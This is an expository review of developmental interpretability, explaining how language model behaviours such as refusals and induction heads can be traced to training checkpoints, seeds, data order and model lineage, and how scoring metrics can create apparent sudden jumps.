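# Explaining model behaviour through training history and model lineage

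## What it means to explain a model by its history

A historical explanation of a language model's behaviour traces it to events in the model's training. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable parts developers fit to enormous amounts of text. When a model refuses a request or makes a characteristic mistake, researchers can examine the finished network and describe the computation behind the response, which is called its mechanism. They can also study the model's training to find out when it began to respond that way, which data or rewards caused the change, and whether the behaviour came from an older model. This historical research is called training dynamics or developmental interpretability. It relies on copies of a model saved partway through training, training runs that differ in one respect, and comparisons between models with a common ancestor.

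### How training proceeds

Text reaches the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The result depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. The weights are random at first, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program then takes a batch of text, measures how badly the network predicts each next token (the loss), works out which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in that direction. This is gradient descent. In its simplest form one step reads

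θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇Lₖ(θₖ)

where θₖ stands for all the weights after k steps, Lₖ for the loss on the current batch, ∇Lₖ for the slope of that loss with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. Practical versions add refinements, but the formula already contains the reason why history might matter. The finished weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all the updates, and each update depends on the weights that earlier updates left behind. The same data in a different order can therefore give a different network. How different is a matter for experiment.

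Developers run this procedure several times, on different material. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. One late pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, was saved after roughly 4 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is often a poor assistant. Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The network still predicts next tokens, but in example conversations that show how an assistant should answer. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, used 100,000 such examples for their versions of OLMo, including some refusals of harmful requests.

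Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Lu and colleagues used 60,000 pairs and a method called direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Throughout training, the method compares the model with a frozen copy of the fine-tuned version to keep it from drifting too far. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The reinforcement learning task in their study was to find the greatest common divisor of two integers, which a program can check. All training after pretraining counts as post-training. Developers differ in which of these methods they use and in what order.

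### Checkpoints, seeds and lineages

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can run the same test at different points in training and see when the result changes, although the checkpoints don't show the individual changes that happened between them. They can also restart training from a checkpoint with different data and compare the outcomes.

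A training run is one complete execution of training. Its seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces a second network from the same data recipe, meaning the corpus and the decisions on how to filter and mix it. A researcher with only one run cannot tell whether an oddity in the model comes from the recipe or from an accident of that run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that separating the two takes at least two runs of the same recipe, each followed by the same post-training.

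Anyone with a base model's weights can train them further, so one base model can have many descendants. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B alongside two of its descendants, Meta's own Instruct version and a version fine-tuned on a public dataset called Tulu 3. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, made three more from the same base model. These five models form a family because they all started from the same weights. Models can also descend from others through text, because developers often train a new model on an older one's outputs, and the new model may then inherit habits without inheriting any weights. A model's lineage is the chain of models it descends from, and anyone making a claim about lineage has to state whether it concerns weights or outputs.

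### Two explanations of one refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, declines to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce the toxic gas chloramine when mixed. It will write one for either chemical alone.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explained this refusal by its mechanism, tracing the computation that produced it. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so they built a stand-in for the network out of 30 million "features", units that more often correspond to one recognisable concept. Because the model opens its refusals with "I apologize", they worked backwards from the word "I" to the features that promoted it. Beyond this prompt, they found that features for particular dangers feed into features that respond to harmful requests in general, typically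 in a conversation between a person and an assistant, which in turn trigger a refusal. To test this account, they suppressed the main features in the real model and recorded what it wrote instead.

It does not establish where the features came from. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns many separate kinds of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning then combines these into a general category of harmful request. Their evidence is indirect. The features for particular dangers respond mostly to text like that found in pretraining, and a feature set built from pretraining data alone contained very few refusal features. Testing the idea directly would require the model from before fine-tuning.

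Du and colleagues compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two post-trained descendants, Tulu and Instruct. They gave each version 100 harmful prompts and counted the answers that began with a stock refusal phrase. The base model refused 21% of the time, Tulu 99% and Instruct 98%, so both descendants acquired most of their refusal behaviour after pretraining. True and false statements differ along a consistent direction in the models' internal activity. Post-training left that direction almost unchanged but considerably altered the corresponding direction for refusal.

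The 21% also needs explaining, because nobody had yet trained the base model to be an assistant. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that three other base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, against 90% for their chat versions. One possible source is ChatGPT transcripts containing refusals, which have spread across the web since late 2022, since developers pretrain on web text. But LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half the requests, though in a blunter style than its chat version. Other possible causes are developers' filtering of the corpus and synthetic text within it. The exact refusal rates deserve little weight because they shift with small changes to the prompt. Settling the question would require examining the pretraining data, and for two of the three models the developers have not disclosed enough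 of it.

Training history also shapes a model's mechanisms, so the two kinds of explanation are connected. Nguyen and colleagues trained each of three base models to refuse using three methods: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on examples that include written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and a preference method called ORPO. In all three model families, the reasoning examples produced the most distinctive refusal direction. After plain fine-tuning, the component with the largest effect on refusal in Llama was an attention head, which moves information between tokens. After fine-tuning with reasoning, it was a layer that processes each token separately. The comparison with ORPO is less controlled because ORPO needs pairs of answers and its training set was smaller.

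Lu and colleagues took the opposite approach, studying models that behaved alike but had different training histories. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B at about 49 billion tokens and continued its pretraining in six branches, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. After identical fine-tuning, the branches refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. All six then received the same preference training, which happened to reduce refusals. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the branch whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text, but by only 24.0 points in the branch whose pretraining ended with text about safety. The safety text had this effect only if it came at the end of pretraining, so the result is an example of path dependence, in which the order of training events matters as well as their content. The effect nearly disappeared when those last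 tokens made up a very small share of pretraining.

Preference training started from the fine-tuned weights, so whatever made one branch keep more of its refusals was already in those weights. A model's history affects its later behaviour only through its present state, so a complete description of the mechanism would, in principle, make the history redundant for predicting what the model does next. Such descriptions are a long way off. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In the meantime, a training record may give reason to suspect a difference that behavioural tests and current tools for examining a model's internals would miss. A developer who wants the next model to turn out differently also needs to know what to change in its training, and a description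 of the finished network does not provide that by itself.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists make a similar distinction. The proximate cause of a bird's autumn migration is a change in the living bird's hormones as the days shorten. The ultimate cause is in the species' past, when birds that left before winter raised more young than birds that stayed. Even a perfect account of the hormones would not explain why the bird has that response.

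In this analogy, the features behind a refusal are its proximate cause and the training events are its ultimate cause. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) use "ultimate cause" in this sense in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, where they complain that most work on mechanisms neglects the ultimate cause of the structures it finds. Naomi Saphra, one of their co-authors, makes the same distinction in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Most of her colleagues try to find out how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way.

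The analogy with evolution is loose, because evolution sorts a population of organisms over generations, while gradient descent repeatedly alters one network. Training is more like the growth of an embryo. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) makes this comparison and likens the study of finished mechanisms to anatomy. But biologists usually place an individual's development among the proximate causes. A network has no separate species history behind its growth, unless its ancestors among earlier models count as one, so its proximate and ultimate causes are less distinct than a bird's. Researchers who study networks also have a practical advantage over biologists, because given the data and computing power, they can repeat the training with one event removed.

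### From an essay to a research programme

Saphra made her case in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. The title is her name for methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it got there. She worries that such methods produce just-so stories. A researcher finds a tidy pattern inside the network, assumes it serves the behaviour of interest, and has no way to notice that it might be there for some other reason.

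Evolutionary biology suggests several reasons why a trained model might contain a particular structure. The structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having had a function earlier in training that it has since lost. It may depend on another structure, as complex eyes could develop only after simple light sensing. Structures may also compete, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell can manage with poorer sight. Or a structure may be a side effect of training that never had a use. The clearest example is of a vestigial structure. Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats, and they seemed to be an obvious part of how the network tells the classes apart. But when researchers kept such neurons from developing during training, performance improved. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that identified the neurons as a remnant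 of early training.

An experiment settled that case, and Saphra acknowledges that watching a model train could not have done so alone. "Causal claims require interventions", she writes, and she compares this to research on antibiotic resistance, where biologists have to expose bacteria to the drug instead of waiting for a natural experiment. She also grants that some claims need no history, for instance that a certain neuron responds to a certain property of the text. She proposes only that whoever analyses a trained model should repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints and see whether the explanation still makes sense.

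She gives an example from her own research. Her co-authors had fine-tuned text classifiers with many seeds and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that handled unfamiliar inputs differently. The natural explanation was that training had carried the models into separate valleys of the loss, which they could not easily leave. But one cluster might have held models that were learning more slowly and would later join the other. Nobody could tell which explanation was right from the finished models. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, while some others crossed over to the better cluster. The first explanation was therefore largely right, though it did not hold for every model.

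Saphra says the extra checks require few resources, which is true for anyone who has the checkpoints. Two years later, in the Quanta Magazine interview, she named access as one of the biggest hurdles, because companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints and access to more than one run of a large model is even rarer.

In July 2023 Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed a more specific programme in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They acknowledge in a footnote that Saphra had already proposed much the same basic idea. They add an emphasis on transitions, which are changes in behaviour or internal structure that take up only a short part of training. They expect to detect these with quantities from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, and hope to understand a network one transition at a time. Their immediate aims are to detect when structure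 changes, find the weights involved and relate the change to what the network already contains. Ultimately, they hope to prevent dangerous capabilities from forming, or to stop training when one begins to form.

Their case rests on what they present as a working hypothesis, that enough of what a network learns arrives in transitions for these to organise the study of the rest. They list ways it could be false. Most structure might build up gradually. Transitions might be too frequent to sort through, so large that each one involves most of the network, or so isolated from one another that they never add up to an account of the whole. In the discussion under the post, the researcher John Wentworth gave a reason to care about transitions even if much learning is gradual. An observer can extrapolate while a model changes slowly, but extrapolation fails when it changes suddenly, so a safety problem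 could then arise without warning.

Biderman and colleagues, whose position paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, are less committed to any one theory. Their title borrows a film-making phrase about leaving mistakes for the editors to fix. They think AI developers do the same when they patch a model's bad behaviour with further fine-tuning without asking how it arose. They propose to judge progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before. The first is predicting a property of a model before its training run has finished, and ideally before it has begun. The second is intervening, which means recognising that a run is heading towards a bad result and redirecting it while it is under way. The third is design, in which developers choose the properties they want and construct a training procedure that reliably produces them.

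Of these abilities, only prediction is in regular use, mainly to forecast a model's final pretraining loss from its size and computing budget. The paper describes progress on bias, robustness and safety as uneven, and design is still far off. For example, a developer might want an image generator to depict women in each profession at the rate found in labour statistics. No known training method achieves this, including matching that rate in the training images. The paper also warns that being able to predict or design a model's behaviour is not the same as explaining it. A curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything, and a developer might find a recipe that works by trying enough of them.

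Critics can answer that post-training repairs work well enough in practice, or that safety work cannot wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues concede that such repairs are often necessary and want to supplement them with the study of training. Their strongest argument is that an account of a training process can apply to every model the process produces, while an account of a finished network covers only one set of weights.

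To explain a behaviour by its history, such as the refusal of the bleach and ammonia request, a researcher has to answer three questions. The first is when the behaviour appeared, which requires checkpoints and a test that gives meaningful results on a half-trained model. The second is what produced it, which requires a possible cause, such as a body of text or a reward, and some way to train again without it. The third is which ancestor it came from, which requires knowing how the models are descended from one another and having enough of the relatives to compare.

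## Choosing models whose training record can be used

Developers usually publish a model as one set of final weights. Explaining its behaviour historically also requires checkpoints, the training data in the order the model received it, other training runs of the same recipe, and documented descendants. No public collection supplies all of these for large models, so the choice of models limits the questions a researcher can answer.

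### What each part of the record is for

Checkpoints are needed to establish when a behaviour appeared, because no test on the finished model can show this. Restarting training from a checkpoint requires the optimiser state as well as the saved weights. For Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, this state consists of running averages of recent slopes, which Adam uses to size each update. A run that restarts without them makes different updates from the ones the original run would have made. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) restarted a small model from the Pythia collection at step 50,000 of 143,000, restored its optimiser state and continued its original stream of data, with statements about an invented taxonomy mixed in.

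That experiment also depended on knowing the order of the data. Without it, a researcher can see that a behaviour appeared between two checkpoints but cannot look up what the model was trained on in between, or repeat that part of training with some of the text changed. A copy of the corpus does not show which text the model was trained on, or when. The Pile, the English corpus behind Pythia, has 334 billion tokens, but the standard Pythia models trained on only 300 billion, so about a tenth of the corpus went unused. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) therefore published a tool that reconstructs every batch. They also repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine forms, which reduced gender bias on a benchmark.

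Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olmo 3* that most leading work on reinforcement learning with checkable answers starts from models whose pretraining data are not public. If those data contained the test questions, training with a meaningless reward can appear to work as well as training with a correct one.

Without repeated runs, a finding applies only to one trained model and not to its training recipe, as Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues stress in *The MultiBERTs* (2021). Publishing the seed does not remove the need for repeated runs or saved weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* describes two attempts to repeat a released run from its own seed on other hardware. When compared by which attacks got past their refusals, the new models were barely more similar to the original than models from different seeds were.

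When a model's descendants are documented, researchers can tell which part of post-training added a behaviour. Model names are a poor guide to descent. For example, the list of models in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) shows that Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct descends from a base model released under the name Olmo 3. *Coopshift* (2026) covers seven lineages, each with a base model, a fine-tuned version and a version with further post-training. In one of them, SmolLM2-1.7B, the fine-tuned model's documentation lists its parent as a variant adapted to longer texts rather than the published base model. Comparing the published base and fine-tuned models therefore mixes the effects of fine-tuning and that adaptation. This comparison is impossible for Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model, because its developer never released the base model.

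### The main public collections

The collections differ mainly in what their builders varied. In the table, M and B stand for millions and billions of weights, and token counts are per model.

| Collection | What varies | Models | Checkpoints | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | Seed | 25 | 25 final, plus 28 for each of five runs | Up to 262 billion |
| Pythia (2023) | Size (70M to 12B), duplicate text kept or removed | 16 | 154 per model | About 300 billion |
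| PolyPythias (2025) | Seed (10), size (14M to 410M) | 50 | 154 per model | About 300 billion |
| DataDecide (2025) | Data recipe (25), size (4M to 1B), seed (3) | 1,050 | Over 30,000 | Up to 100 billion |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Training stage, at 7B and 32B | Two base models and their descendants | All intermediate checkpoints | Up to 5.9 trillion, then 150 to 200 billion |
| Olmicro (2026) | Size (275M to 2.7B) | 5 | 1,707 | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion, then 200 billion |

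Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, is the usual choice for separating the effect of model size from that of training time. Within each version of the corpus, models of all eight sizes were trained on the same batches in the same order, so differences in the data cannot explain why a large and a small model differ at step 20,000. But Pythia has only one run for each combination of size and corpus. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more seeds at each of five small sizes. Two of the resulting 50 runs, both at 410M, had sudden loss spikes and finished with accuracy unlike that of the other runs.

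In most of the new runs, the seed changes both the starting weights and the data. Some versions of the 160M model keep the starting weights and change only the data order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used these versions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* to test which of the two matters when one model passes a preference to another.

The MultiBERTs are an older collection of 25 training runs of BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns to fill in masked words in a text instead of predicting the next one. Only five runs have intermediate checkpoints, the first at step 20,000, so the collection is more useful for comparing finished models than for finding when changes occurred during training. Sellam and colleagues also supplied a statistical method that works for any collection with several seeds. It repeatedly draws random samples of the seeds and test questions, both with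 replacement, and recomputes the average score each time. The spread of these averages shows how much the result depends on the particular runs and questions. A comparison of two conditions is more precise when they come in pairs, such as each pretrained model with and without a certain treatment, because differences between seeds then partly cancel.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the collection to use for questions about the training corpus. It contains models trained on 25 data recipes, some of which differ by a single choice, such as leaving out computer code or Reddit text. Each recipe was run with three random seeds, but below 1B parameters the second and third runs stop at a quarter of the full computing budget, so only the 1B models allow a comparison of three finished runs. Even at 1B, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds is up to 2 percentage points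 on most tasks for some recipes, so a smaller difference between two recipes is weak evidence that one is better.

None of these four collections includes models trained as assistants, so researchers can't use them to directly explain a behaviour like the refusal of the bleach and ammonia request. They can use the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the data and checkpoints from all three stages of base training: general pretraining, a second stage of 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and instructions, and a third on long documents. They also released the data for the supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning that follow. A separate branch goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For the 32B model, the developers ran the second stage twice in parallel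 and merged the resulting weights, so a change in behaviour at that point may come from the merging and not from the training text.

The newest collection is Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as Pythia's approach applied to a newer generation of models, and Ai2's *Olmicro* page offers the full training state needed to restart runs. Olmicro has only one model per size, so it cannot replace PolyPythias. Only a fifth of its layers use attention, and the rest carry information forward in a running summary of the text, so findings about attention heads in Pythia may not apply to Olmicro.

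Researchers can also train the models in a public collection further. In the study of jailbreaks, the team gave DataDecide's 1B models identical safety training. This produced related assistants with known recipes and several seeds, a combination no existing collection offered.

### How to space the checkpoints

A collection with hundreds of checkpoints can still miss a change if they fall in the wrong places. Suppose a transition lasts from step a to step b. If the developer saves the model at a fixed interval of Δ steps, about

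(b − a) / Δ

checkpoints fall inside the transition. With logarithmic spacing, each checkpoint comes at r times the step number of the one before, and the count is about

ln(b/a) / ln r.

Evenly spaced checkpoints are better for capturing transitions that last many steps, whenever they occur. Logarithmically spaced checkpoints are better for transitions during which the step number grows by a large factor, which is typical of changes early in training.

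In the PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues found that models begin to learn gender agreement, as in "the girl saw herself", between steps 100 and 1,000, which is less than 1% of the 143,000 training steps. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the formula gives 0.9 checkpoints in this period, but there are none. The nearest are at step 0, before learning starts, and step 1,000, when the period is over. If the step number doubles from one checkpoint to the next, the formula gives 3.3, and there are three, at steps 128, 256 and 512.

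The formation of induction heads, a slightly later transition, is harder to observe. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Kendiukhov reports that they form after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is steps 1,192 to 2,384 in Pythia at 2,097,152 tokens per step.

| Schedule over 143,000 steps | Inside steps 100 to 1,000 | Inside steps 1,192 to 2,384 | Longest gap |
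|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 steps | 0 | 1 | 1,000 steps |
| Doubling | 3 | 1 | 65,536 steps |
| Pythia's schedule | 3 | 1 | 1,000 steps |
| Each step number 8% larger | About 30 | 9 | About 10,700 steps |

Pythia has checkpoints at doubling steps up to step 512 and every 1,000 steps after that. This covers late training well, but the step count doubles between the checkpoints at 1,000 and 2,000, and only the one at step 2,000 captures the formation of induction heads. The schedule in the last row spreads the same number of checkpoints, 154, logarithmically over the whole run. It captures both early transitions in detail but leaves gaps of more than 20 billion tokens near the end. A developer who can store about 230 checkpoints can cover both early and late training well by using the 8% spacing until step 13,000, where the gap between checkpoints reaches 1,000 steps, and then saving every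 1,000 steps.

Many public models have no checkpoints from early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which studies changes around step 1,000, lists the model suites it could not use. Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000, by which time the 7B model has been trained on about 4 billion tokens. TinyLlama's first checkpoint comes after 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart. The earlier OLMo 2 has a better record of early training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, spaced logarithmically from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens.

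As in that example, researchers often test only some of the available checkpoints, because each test takes computing time. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 21 checkpoints from the first stage of Olmo 3. They are far apart in the middle of training, with none between steps 512,000 and 1,024,000, and close together just before the stage ends. It makes sense to start with a sparse selection like this and then test the remaining checkpoints in any interval where the result changed.

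### Limits of size and access

Collections that vary a factor systematically stop at small sizes: 410 million weights for PolyPythias, 1 billion for DataDecide and 12 billion for Pythia. Some single models with open data are larger. Ettinger and colleagues compare theirs with two that have 70 billion weights, Apertus and K2-V2, but even these are smaller than OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion in 2020. Small models also lack many of the behaviours that people want explained. According to Ai2, the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, so researchers cannot use it to study when a model learns to answer them.

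Cost is the main reason to use small models for experiments that need repeated training runs. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of the 32B Olmo 3 Think model at 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at market prices, and training it with ten different seeds would cost ten times as much. The smallest Olmicro model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight processors, so a university group could afford repeated runs.

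How well findings from small models carry over to larger ones depends on what the researcher measures. Average scores are fairly predictable. A trend line through the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the benchmark average of the largest to within 0.3 points. It is harder to predict which of two recipes will work better. Magnusson and colleagues used 150M models to pick the better recipe at 1B and were right about 80% of the time. Particular behaviours can be absent below a certain size. In Pythia, accuracy on some tasks comes to depend on how often the relevant terms occur in the corpus, but only after step 65,000 and mainly in models of 2.8B and above. A researcher who studied only the 1B model would have concluded that no such link develops. Small models can also show changes that larger ones do not. Van der Wal and colleagues saw accuracy fall between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every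 size except their largest.

Companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints of the models they sell, but some have published them for smaller models, including Cerebras for Cerebras-GPT and Hugging Face for SmolLM3. NVIDIA recently did so for the post-training of Nemotron-Cascade. The pretraining data of its base model, Qwen3-8B, are not public, so researchers can study how NVIDIA changed the model but not how the base model acquired its original behaviour. Sometimes the most useful records are private. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten unreleased runs of Llama-2-7B with different seeds and 21 checkpoints, which would extend research on seeds to a model 17 times the size of their largest.

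When a developer publishes the whole training recipe, others can produce the missing runs. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers repeated the first two stages of Olmo 3 7B's training from scratch on Google's processors and matched the original on held-out tests. The DataDecide reruns suggest that such a copy should count as another run of the recipe, not as a replacement for the original, because two models can match on average and still respond differently to individual prompts.

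## Dating a behaviour and telling a real transition from a measurement effect

The date estimated for a behaviour from a series of checkpoints depends on the test, the rule for what counts as a change, and the training run that produced the checkpoints. Researchers disagree about how many of the sudden changes reported in the literature were real changes in the models and how many were effects of the scoring.

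### How to date a behaviour

The behaviour first needs a definition that a program can apply. "Refuses harmful requests" is too vague, but a program can check the replies to a fixed set of prompts for stock refusal phrases. The test also has to work on a half-trained model. An early checkpoint may favour the right answer to a multiple-choice question and still score zero because it does not reply with a letter.

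The behaviour is best measured in two ways. A pass/fail measure, such as the share of prompts the model refuses, is closest to what people care about. A continuous measure, such as the log-probability of a refusal phrase after each prompt, can show progress before the first refusal appears. Running both on every checkpoint gives a range, from the last checkpoint without the behaviour to the first one with it. The range can be very wide for models without early checkpoints. For example, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses the open model Apertus-8B, whose first checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens.

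Researchers also need a rule for deciding at which checkpoint a change occurred. The simplest rule picks the first checkpoint that scores above a threshold, but a single lucky score can make that date too early. *Learning to Read Out* dates when a simple classifier can read 35 categories from a model's output weights, and it requires accuracy to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row. The threshold is 55% or 5 points above the accuracy at step 0, whichever is higher. Controls with shuffled labels show how well the classifier would do by chance.

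In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) use binary search to find when a Pythia model's most likely next token becomes the correct one, which means testing about eight of the 154 checkpoints. This works only if a behaviour stays once it has appeared, which they confirmed for their tasks. It would be unreliable for refusals, because later training can reduce them.

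The kind of threshold used to date a behaviour can change the conclusion. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) dated when models from four families learned 91 simple tasks, using checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart. With a fixed threshold of 80% accuracy, the tasks appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order). The agreement did not hold when the threshold was a set fraction of each model's own best score on the task. Under that rule, even a task that a model never learns well receives a date.

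Liu and colleagues also found that two-step tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" and writing it in capitals, usually appeared after the tasks they combine. Some of this order may come from the scoring. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. The combined task then reaches 80% accuracy later than its parts, even if the model learns no new skill in between.

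The last step is to repeat the procedure on other runs of the same recipe and date each run separately.

### The formation of induction heads

The best-known transition in language model training is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, these attention heads make "Dursley" more likely as the next token.

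In the simplest version, this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Dursley" records that "Mr" came just before it. When "Mr" appears again, the induction head attends to that position and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model has never seen together. Olsson and colleagues therefore used repeated sequences of random tokens to identify induction heads, because memorised phrases don't help to predict them.

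Induction heads should help with in-context learning, which here means using earlier text to predict later tokens better. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in average loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

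Induction heads formed in the same period. The loss also fell faster for a while, which left a visible bump in the curve. Because the loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, a bump implies a widespread change. One-layer models, which cannot combine two heads to form an induction head, had no bump and little in-context learning.

The changes in individual predictions fit this explanation. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, models got better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

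All this evidence is correlational, but Olsson and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they altered the models. In the first, they changed the architecture so that each head could match on the previous token directly, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they had without the change. In the second, they disabled individual heads in small trained models. In models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. In small models that also had feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, disabling the heads reduced in-context learning, but it was harder to say how much of it they accounted for.

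They had no such tests for their large models, only about 15 checkpoints and a single run of each model, so the coincidence in time is weaker evidence there. They suggest that models may instead learn at this point to combine their layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The constant score after the transition doesn't settle the matter either, since the mechanism behind it could change without changing the score.

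*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) provides firmer evidence in a much simpler model, whose behaviour researchers could describe with 19 numbers. Three of these grew large during training and together form an induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the loss dropped in much the same way, but slightly sooner.

The date of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens does not hold for all training data. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) studied models with about a billion active weights and found that induction heads were complete after about 6 billion tokens on the Pile, but only after 20 to 23 billion on DCLM, a newer web corpus. In the DCLM models, attention sinks, in which heads direct much of their attention to the marker at the start of the text, developed 10 to 20 times later than induction heads. A label such as "the induction phase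 transition" can therefore refer to two separate events.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained the 14M Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps up to step 20,000, to see the heads form in more detail than the published checkpoints allow. The data order and hardware were different, so this counts as a new run.

Even a precise date does not identify the text responsible. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that induction heads formed suddenly, between steps 1,400 and 1,500, although the examples that contributed most to them were spread evenly over training. When researchers replaced influential examples from that period, influential examples from earlier or later in training worked better as replacements than random text did. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in that period. The transition seems to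 have depended on suitable text accumulating over training, not on anything special that the model received at that moment.

### How a metric can create a jump

The main objection to claims of sudden change comes from a debate about model size. Researchers had described "emergent abilities" that large models have, small models lack, and nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric, an argument that also applies to jumps between checkpoints.

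Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent. It then gets an entire answer of L tokens right with probability

p^L

For a ten-token answer, an even improvement per token looks like this:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 |
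| 3 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.349 |

More than two-thirds of the rise in exact match comes between the last two checkpoints, although the model improved by the same amount from each checkpoint to the next. If we date the ability to when the score reaches 50%, it appears at checkpoint 1 when measured by per-token accuracy, but exact match is still below 50% at checkpoint 5. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because on 100 questions the model at checkpoint 1 would average 0.1 correct answers and usually score zero. The jump disappears on a logarithmic scale, where the natural logarithm of exact match goes from −6.9 to −5.1, −3.6, −2.2 and −1.1.

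Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly as model size increased. When answers were scored by exact match, accuracy on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers rose sharply in the larger models. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

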